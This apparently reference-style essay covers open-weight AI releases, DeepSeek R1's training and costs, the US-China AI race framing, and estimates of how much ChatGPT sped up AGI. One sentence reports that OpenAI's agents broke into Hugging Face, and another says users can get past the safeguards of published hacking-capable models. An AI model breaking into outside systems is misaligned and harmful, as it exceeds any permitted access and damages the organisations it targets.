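In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 and let almost anyone use it commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask permission, and nobody could use its output to improve a competing language model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, objected that a model with such restrictions was not open source (Entrepreneur, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*).

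Zuckerberg set out his reasons a year later in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that open models would give more people the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive. He also expected competition to stay so strong that releasing any one model would give up little advantage. This last point is a version of the replaceability argument, and it weakens the first, because a published model that gives rivals little can't do much to spread power among them.

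Meta also had commercial reasons to release its models openly. Columbia Journalism Review reported that analysts thought Meta gained from a free model that other companies would host because, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, it had no cloud-computing business through which to sell AI. Zuckerberg had long resented having to build his apps on Apple's terms, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI as well.

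Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for open-weight releases has varied. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 Meta withheld the weights of its next major model, Muse Spark. In August it published the weights of a different model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg argued again that a few companies should not control superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a reply from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who asked why Meta thought anyone could control something so much smarter than people.

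### What Chinese developers took from LLaMA

Chinese companies did not have to steal LLaMA's design, because Meta had published it. Their technical reports say fairly openly what they used.

| Model | Developer | What it took from Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (2023) | Alibaba | Most of LLaMA's design, with changes |
| Yi (2023) | 01.AI | Design and code, but not weights |
| DeepSeek LLM (2024) | DeepSeek | Most of the detailed design, but not weights |
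| Six small versions of R1 (2025) | DeepSeek | Weights of two Llama 3 models; the other four used Qwen's |

A company that borrows a design still has to pay for training. LLaMA's design was also mostly a combination of other people's ideas. Touvron and colleagues credit its main features to GPT-3, Google's PaLM and GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model. Chinese engineers could have read the same papers, but LLaMA saved them from having to work out which combination worked.

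The full-sized R1 relied much less on Meta's work. By December 2024, DeepSeek had replaced important parts of the LLaMA design with its own. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that copying Llama made sense for a company that wanted to launch products quickly, but that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, so it had to study new designs. LLaMA probably saved DeepSeek some early experiments, but it was not what made R1 possible.

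### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI had introduced reasoning models in September 2024 with o1-preview, which wrote a long chain of thought before answering. The company hid most of that reasoning from users and did not explain in detail how it trained the model. DeepSeek published a method that achieved similar results.

DeepSeek began with its general language model, V3, and gave it tasks whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics problems with one correct result or programs that had to pass a set of tests. Training on these tasks did not require the human preferences that RLHF relies on. For each task, the model wrote a group of solutions. A simple program scored each one, mostly on whether the answer was right, and training made the higher-scoring solutions more likely.

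To decide how strongly to encourage or discourage a solution, DeepSeek compared its score r with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one solution in four is right, it scores 1 and the others score 0. Subtracting the average, 0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives the right solution an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Success on a hard problem therefore counts for more than success on an easy one. Because the average serves as the estimate of the model's expected score, DeepSeek did not need a second large network to produce one.

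DeepSeek first tried this without showing the model any worked examples. On a 2024 mathematics contest for strong American school students, the share of problems it solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model learned to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, but the solutions mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and added training for ordinary questions. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

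Others would soon have published something similar, so DeepSeek probably brought public knowledge of the method forward by only weeks or months. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, had described reinforcement learning on checkable answers in November 2024. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a report on its own reasoning model in the same week as R1, though it did not release the weights.

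### What the $5.6 million paid for

Many news reports said R1 had cost less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model R1 was built on. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said clearly that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research or failed experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Google's memo, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent more than $500 million on chips. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

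Dario Amodei wrote that month that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable model from 2024, for a few tens of millions of dollars. He has an interest in playing down a competitor, but he compares the same kind of cost for both models. On that basis DeepSeek had trained its model several times more cheaply, which is impressive but roughly what one would expect from some months of general progress. The gap in price to customers was larger. R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of a word), against $60 for o1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research institute that measures AI progress, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at 30 times lower cost.

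### The reaction in the United States

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, wiping out about $589 billion of market value, the most any company had ever lost in a day. Investors reasoned that AI companies would buy fewer chips if they could train good models with less computing power. If the investors had been right, R1 would have slowed the spending race. But the big American companies kept to their spending plans, and Nvidia's shares passed their old peak in June. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had argued on the day of the fall that people would use far more AI as it became cheaper.

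Altman's response that day is the clearest evidence that R1 made a competitor hurry. He praised the model, called it invigorating to have a new rival, and wrote, "we will pull up some releases". That is racing under the definition that counts any speeding up out of fear of a rival. It is harder to show that OpenAI brought any release forward by much. It released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but Altman had already said on 17 January that it would come out in about two weeks.

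R1 also made American companies more open. Altman admitted that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about publishing models, and in August 2025 the company released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. A month earlier, the US government's AI plan had encouraged American developers to publish more of their models.

Other officials mainly wanted to hold China back. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call, and politicians treated it as proof of a national contest. Amodei argued for tighter limits on advanced chip sales to China. In April the government required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for Chinese customers, but in July it agreed to let sales resume.

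### Bostrom on openness and the leader's lead

Nick Bostrom had already worked through the likely effects of openness in a 2017 paper in *Global Policy*. His answer depends partly on whom openness is supposed to benefit. Many people alive today will die before advanced AI arrives if it comes slowly, so they have a reason to want it sooner. Future generations would lose little if it came a few years later, but they would lose everything in a catastrophe, so someone who cares mostly about them should accept a slower pace in exchange for more safety.

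He worried mainly that sharing research and code would shrink the leading developer's lead. If a safety measure takes six months, a developer that is a year ahead can adopt it and still finish first, but one that is four months ahead has to choose between adopting it and finishing first.

The argument needs a qualification when applied to published weights. Releasing LLaMA's weights could not shorten OpenAI's lead over Meta, because Meta already had the model. The release helped developers who trailed Meta, and it would have threatened OpenAI only if one of them had used the weights to get close to the frontier. R1 did more to inform the leading companies, because it showed every American laboratory that DeepSeek was close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to drop precautions.

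### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which no closed model was clearly better, using a score that combines many tests. The average lag is six months if the open model must have the higher score. Epoch thinks even this may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies with closed models don't release everything they have. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

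In July 2026, AISI compared open and closed models on hacking skills only. It found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models from 2025 had been six to ten months behind. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI warned that open models might not match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

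In October 2026, Epoch put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the leading models on Epoch's own measure of hacking skills. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American government test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both Chinese, are now among the strongest open models. On this record, open models have stayed a few months behind, without a clear trend towards catching up.

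### Whether open models feed the race

The lag measures how capable the companies that publish weights are, not how publishing affects the race. Alibaba is also not far behind, though it keeps some of its best models closed. The effect of publishing has to be judged by what other developers did with the releases.

The cost of entering the race fell. According to Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, the model it published in July 2025, the design closely follows DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot still paid for its own training and already had skilled researchers, but DeepSeek's work spared it a good deal of experimenting. A year later, Moonshot was one of the world's strongest developers of open-weight models.

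Open models could also weaken the race by making it less profitable. If a free model matches an expensive one within months, investors may stop paying for the expensive one. In AISI's tests, a long hacking run cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But low prices have not yet hurt the leaders much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that Anthropic's annual revenue has passed $65 billion. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that earned Anthropic its money, so the leaders' profits may now come under more pressure. Even then, a company with only four months to earn back the cost of a model might hurry to build the next one instead of giving up.

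There is little sign that good free models have made people less likely to start a laboratory out of fear that Google or OpenAI will own AI, though they should also have this effect. Musk founded xAI in the same year that Meta published Llama 2, and no leading company has said it slowed down because open models made a monopoly less likely. People who feared a monopoly on AGI mostly feared whoever would build it first, so a free copy four months later might not reassure them.

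The political effect of open-weight releases is clearer evidence that they sped up the race. By the summer of 2026 many AI researchers and executives wanted a coordinated slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* cited Chinese open-weight models as one reason American companies and officials were afraid to slow down alone. A closed Chinese model of the same quality would have frightened them too. But even if companies agree to slow down, they can't withdraw an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so each release reduces what a slowdown could control.

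### Whether a publisher answers for what others build

Suppose a gardener gives cuttings of a fast-spreading bamboo to anyone who asks, with a note saying to keep it in a pot. One neighbour plants it beside a stream, and it takes over the bank. The neighbour is mostly to blame, but the gardener shares some of the blame because she knew that bamboo spreads, that people ignore notes, and that nobody could dig it all out once it spread. If a garden centre was going to sell the same bamboo a month later anyway, she is responsible for only about a month's growth.

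In a US Senate (2023) letter, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Zuckerberg that the leak was predictable and that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They granted that open models help researchers and small companies, but complained that Meta seemed to have done no serious risk assessment. Experts quoted by VentureBeat called the letter a threat to open-source AI. The senators were at least right that the leak was predictable, because Meta knew it was sending a copyable file to many outsiders. Meta also can't treat what people built on LLaMA as an unwelcome surprise, because it said in its announcement that it looked forward to seeing what the community would "eventually build".

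The leak's effect may have been short-lived. In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon-40B, a large model it had trained from scratch. Training began in December 2022, so LLaMA did not prompt the work, though the excitement over LLaMA may have encouraged the institute to publish the model. On this evidence, Meta brought forward the arrival of capable open models by about three months. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta published its models deliberately. Meta's licence banned military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model.

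DeepSeek placed almost no limits on the use of R1 and said others could train their own models on its output. Liang's reasons were partly practical, since he thought secrecy gave a company only a temporary advantage, while publishing won respect and helped attract talented people. DeepSeek therefore shares responsibility for the competitors it helped, such as Moonshot. It is much less responsible for American alarm, since Altman and Trump chose how to respond, and a cheap Chinese model would have worried them even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private.

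People disagree most about publishing models that are good at hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not use closed American models to study the attack because their safeguards blocked the evidence, so it used GLM-5.2, as henryaj recounts. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, sees this as an argument for openness. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI calls that argument overstated because attackers adapt faster than hospitals do. Both agree that such a model is useful, but its publisher cannot offer it only to defenders. Companies that publish hacking-capable models now have less excuse than Meta had in 2023, because they know the weights will spread and users can get past the safeguards.

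## Describing AI as a race between the United States and China

American politicians and executives had been warning of an AI race with China for more than seven years when DeepSeek-R1 seemed to prove them right. Critics say the race framing was largely untrue when it spread and that repeating it could make it true. They accuse the people who promoted it of making the two governments more afraid of each other.

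### How a description can make itself true

Talk of an AI race between the United States and China can start one, even if each government would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Similarly, a rumour that a sound bank is failing can ruin it, because customers who believe it rush to take out their money.

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both sides at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because the government would take extra risks to beat a rival that isn't competing. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is racing, holding back is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average and racing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so it holds back. At 60%, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing is worth 1.4, so it races.

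A few alarming reports could push one government's estimate past the 50% tipping point. Its rival would then see real spending and secrecy, raise its own estimate and speed up. Both governments would end up with good evidence for a belief that initially had very little evidence behind it.

How much talk of a race matters depends on the payoffs. Under the payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer, racing alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint, so a government that even slightly suspects its rival will race should expect to do better by racing. Their argument therefore relies on each side being able to influence the other. They think a government that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, while one that races may convince its rival that restraint is hopeless.

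In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that race rhetoric could do harm even if nobody was racing. Deciding how to use AI well takes long discussion among many groups, and people who fear an enemy's victory have little patience for that. The rhetoric could also start a real race, in which developers would cut corners on safety and states might come into conflict. Anyone who won might hold dangerous power over everyone else.

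*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeated the warning, arguing that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. But it also said that an AI race had long been established in practice.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), writing that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He thought the real race to AGI was between American companies.

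### Who promoted the idea

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears about Chinese AI to 2017, when China published a national plan for AI. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's leaders had realised the same year that they needed far more computing power than they could afford.

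Other executives cited China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Defence companies cited China to argue for military spending. These early warnings were mostly about technology in general. The idea that the two countries were racing to build AGI, and that the first to build it would permanently dominate the other, became popular in Washington after ChatGPT was released.

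Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise AGI's importance, and wanted the United States to build a lead large enough to give up part of it later for safety work. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

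The heads of the leading laboratories made gentler versions of the argument. Altman's article in The Washington Post in July 2024 ran under the line "A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one." In October, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. The democracies would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became more democratic. Those that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI.

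In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". In July the administration declared in its AI Action Plan that it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

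By September 2026, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that "the Chinese won't pause".

These people did not agree on what winning meant. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objects that the Action Plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, but the plan's supporters couldn't say where the finish line was. Joe Biden's officials and Sacks both wanted to win, but the officials restricted chip sales to China, while Sacks argued for letting China run its AI on American chips. In August 2026, Zuckerberg called for measures that would "slow geopolitical rivals", and Meta published a model that anyone in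 China could download.

Many promoters of the claim that the United States and China are in an AI race stood to gain from it. OpenAI's proposals for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of requests ranging from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules. The promoters' interest is a reason to check the claim, but it does not prove the claim false.

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that the framing comes largely from officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses. It therefore doesn't follow that companies talked an unwilling government into rivalry. Transformer also gives a large role to think tanks, including CSET and RAND, and discloses that its own main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, supported both.

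### What Chinese sources show about China's aims

China's leaders have talked about international competition in AI since at least 2017, so the idea does not come only from Americans. AGI appears much less often in official Chinese documents.

| Date | Source | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's national AI plan | Goal of leading the world in AI by 2030; AI described as a new focus of international competition |
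| October 2018 | Xi Jinping to the Politburo | Order to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies" |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | Call to value the development of general AI and to guard against its risks |
| August 2025 | AI+ Initiative | Plan to spread AI through the economy; no mention of AGI or superintelligence |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |

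Xi's 2018 order to lead in "core technologies", quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), sounds competitive, but those technologies could be chips, factory robots or speech recognition as easily as a machine that matches people at everything. The Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous. Transformer notes that it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a single historic breakthrough.

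In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of major spending on a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government mainly wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need to do.

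Chinese companies have been more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have had far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Other evidence suggests that a race is under way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The money was for the AI industry as a whole, so it is weak evidence of a race to AGI. The travel advice is harder to reconcile with the argument of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cited the free movement of talent between countries as a sign that there was no race.

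One weakness in the case that China isn't racing is that much of it depends on one researcher, Ó hÉigeartaigh. He wrote the 2025 paper and co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the study behind Transformer's article, and both papers against racing cite him. The five sources are therefore not independent, though he may well be right.

The other weakness is that low spending is poor evidence of what a government wants if it can't buy what it needs. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, before most of the evidence about AGI was available. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths, such as its strong manufacturing base and plentiful data. China might have chosen differently if it had had unlimited chips.

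When the AGI version of the story spread in 2023 and 2024, China was trying to lead the world in AI, but there was little public evidence that its government was racing to AGI. Whether it is doing so now is less certain. Chinese companies are only months behind the American leaders on many measures, and the latest five-year plan mentions general AI, though only as something to explore. Rendall and colleagues still concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That seems right based on the public record, though a secret programme might not show up there.

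### The case for naming the rivalry

Defenders of the framing say the two countries are plainly competing and that pretending otherwise would be dishonest. In a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson, whose work is independent of the companies, described two "barely controlled" AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026). Americans also have reason to care who leads because China could use better AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons without ever building AGI.

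Some promoters of the race framing, such as Aschenbrenner, predicted that China would start racing rather than claiming that it already had. If AGI could arrive suddenly and give its owner lasting power, a government that waited for proof of its rival's intentions might act too late.

These arguments justify watching China closely and protecting American laboratories from spies, but not treating every delay as a step towards defeat. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, distinguishes seeking a general technological advantage from racing to build superintelligence. A country can do the first without the second, and most of the good evidence about China concerns the first.

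Even if the rivalry is real, racing may be a bad way to win it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader could keep a decisive lead. Experts generally rate AI companies' computer security at two or three on a scale of one to five, where five means a company can stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. A rival that falls behind could steal the best model, or copy much of its ability by training on its answers. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each model before a stronger one replaces it.

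Rendall and colleagues, writing for people who study war, list three dangers of the race. The United States might lose. The fear of losing might lead one side to attack, especially if it believed that AI would soon let the other find its nuclear submarines. Or both countries might lose control of the AI they had built. Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead to work on safety, because it would work only if China does not intervene while the lead grows and the US government wants to use the lead that way.

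But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, a certainty they consider unrealistic. Bessent's remark matters because a China that would never pause is close to this case, the only one in which they don't oppose racing. His prediction would be easier to assess if the United States had proposed a joint pause and China had refused.

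### The missile gap

Americans had made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union. In October 1957 the Soviets launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The following August, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. The columnist Joseph Alsop published even higher figures, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after the first spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, fewer than the United States had.

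The people involved deserve different amounts of blame. The intelligence analysts had little information about a closed country, and their mistake was largely honest. The US Air Force produced the highest estimates and stood to receive many of the new missiles, so it had more reason than anyone to check its figures but less desire to do so. Kennedy could fairly rely on published claims in 1958. Officials briefed him in the summer of 1960, but historians disagree about how clearly those officials told him that the evidence was weak. President Eisenhower had seen spy-plane photographs that made him doubt the missile gap, but he kept them secret. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

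Kennedy expanded the missile programme after he took office, even though the gap had turned out to favour the United States. Eisenhower had already begun most of the programmes, so the false alarm can explain only part of the build-up. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based long-range missiles. American claims that the Soviet Union was ahead had helped bring this about, although it also had other reasons to build the missiles.

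Altman's reported 2017 warning is the closest match in AI. He made a specific factual claim about a foreign programme to officials who could pay him, and no evidence for it has appeared since. If the report is accurate, he deserves more blame than an analyst who overestimates a threat from poor photographs. Aschenbrenner and Amodei are easier to defend because they made arguments about the future that anyone could read and dispute, but Aschenbrenner wrote about the stakes with much more confidence than the evidence justified.

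The comparison also has limits. Satellite images can show missile launchers and large data centres, but not a government's reasons for building them. Unlike Khrushchev, who boasted of his missiles, China has not boasted of being close to AGI. Its published models show that its technical strength is real, so the doubtful part of the claim is what its leaders want.

### What the framing changed

Race framing influenced how American officials described their actions. According to Transformer, Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior advisers had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the framing led both parties to give up restraints that might slow AI companies.

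The effect of the race framing on particular decisions is hard to establish. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his public objection was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on the day that DeepSeek released R1, and Sacks said that R1 showed Trump had been right. But Trump's party had promised six months earlier to cancel the order, so Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision Trump had already made.

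There is a little evidence of the effect on China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told her colleagues there that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. One remark at a conference can't show that the Chinese government sped up, but it is what one would expect if the race were self-fulfilling.

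Without Altman, Aschenbrenner or Wang, American officials would still have worried about Chinese technology because of China's 2017 plan and the wider quarrel over trade and Taiwan. The promoters persuaded many of these officials that AGI was the finish line and that whoever slowed down would lose everything. That intensified the race among American companies most, because it gave them a patriotic reason to resist rules that would have applied to all of them.

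### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Officials from the two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

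Bessent, who had said the Chinese wouldn't pause, became the main American spokesman for the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They would also be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents, which he hoped would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

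Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". This goes beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. According to China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both Bessent and Xinhua.

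Neither Trump nor Xi offered to slow down. In Shenzhen, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had said in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", which is an easy position for him to take because China is behind. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

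The talks show that governments can describe AI as a race and still cooperate on some of its dangers. An alert channel could also weaken the cycle of suspicion by keeping one country from mistaking an accident in the other for an attack. But it would not show either side how fast the other is moving towards AGI. They would need ways to check each other's data centres and training runs, and they have announced none. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

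## How much particular decisions moved the date of advanced AI

People who accuse a company of speeding up AI rarely say by how much. Most of the acts described so far brought forward a product, a budget or a rival's decision, often by a few months. But releasing a chatbot three months earlier does not necessarily bring AGI forward by three months, because AGI also depends on many other developments that may not happen any sooner.

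In January 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried to estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive because of the ChatGPT launch. They were arguing in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and had already discussed what RLHF contributed technically.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, mainly by setting Google and Microsoft against each other. Christiano thought this was far too high. He took Habryka to mean money for OpenAI, and doubted that the launch had raised even the company's valuation by that much. Habryka had meant investment across the whole industry, including money that Google moved around internally. He put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so by his estimate the launch had added the equivalent of 2–5%.

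Christiano could accept a rise of that size. He estimated that it would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money lasted only one year. He thought the launch had also brought AGI forward in other ways, and he estimated the total effect at one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AGI research speeds up AGI ten times as much as a dollar spent on AI applications. He expected much of the new money to go to companies aiming directly at AGI, so he multiplied its effect by three to five, which raises Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks to 3–10 weeks. The rest came from his belief that the money would attract more money, and from a small chance that the launch had changed the competition enormously. A 10% chance of a one-year shift, for example, adds about five weeks to the average.

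The total of $200 billion to $500 billion was a guess. Another commenter pointed out that a company investing $50 billion in a year would have to hire about 55,000 people, and thought the big companies would invest about $50 billion between them. A smaller total makes the launch more important, since $10 billion is 20% of $50 billion.

### Why the effects need not add up

Christiano also objected to the $10 billion because several other things may also have changed AI investment: OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the invention of the transformer and the release of GPT-3. He thought that if Habryka credited each of them as generously as he credited ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the amount by which investment could plausibly have varied.

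He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. Suppose a hundred independent events are each equally likely to raise or lower investment by $10 billion. Investment would rise by $1 trillion only if all hundred raised it, which is as unlikely as tossing a hundred heads in a row. Usually most of the effects cancel out. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, adds up across independent events, so the total here is 100 × 10² = 10,000, and its square root gives a typical spread of $100 billion. Habryka could therefore credit ChatGPT with $10 billion, and each of 99 other events with the same amount, without implying anything absurd.

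Adding up estimates of how much each act in this history sped up AI would give the total effect only if the acts were independent, and many weren't. ChatGPT, for example, could not have existed without OpenAI or GPT-3. Another commenter gave the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company alone. Each co-founder's effect includes the company's whole effect, so adding the two together counts it twice.

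### Two checks on the estimates

Neither man showed how he got from money to weeks. The two checks below are this reference's own.

Suppose the inputs to AI progress, such as money and computing power, grow at a continuous rate g a year, and that AGI arrives when they reach a certain level. After t years they are e^(gt) times what they are today. A lasting rise of a fraction x multiplies them by 1 + x at every date, so they reach the required level s years sooner, where e^(gs) = 1 + x. This gives

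s = ln(1 + x) / g.

If inputs double every year, g is 0.693, and a rise of 2–5% brings the date forward by 10 to 26 days. If they quadruple every year, it brings the date forward by 5 to 13 days. The effect is smaller when growth is faster because the industry would have reached the same level sooner without the rise. Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks is about what his assumptions imply.

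Habryka's estimate also follows fairly well from his own assumptions. Multiplying 2–5% by three to five gives an effective rise of 6–25%, which brings advanced AI forward by about one to four months if inputs double every year, or two to eight weeks if they quadruple. The two men therefore disagreed mostly about where the new money would go. The size of the industry matters as much. If total investment was only $50 billion, the launch brought the date forward by 48 to 96 days even without Habryka's multiplier.

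The formula assumes that 5% more money buys 5% more of everything that matters. This assumption favors the accusers, because researchers and chips were both scarce in 2023 and some of the money probably just raised their price.

The other check uses release dates. Christiano thought that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had not realised how good language models had become, and that they would probably have found out when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same reaction, ChatGPT's launch brought that reaction forward by just under 15 weeks at most. The top of Habryka's range is slightly above this limit, and all of Christiano's is well below it.

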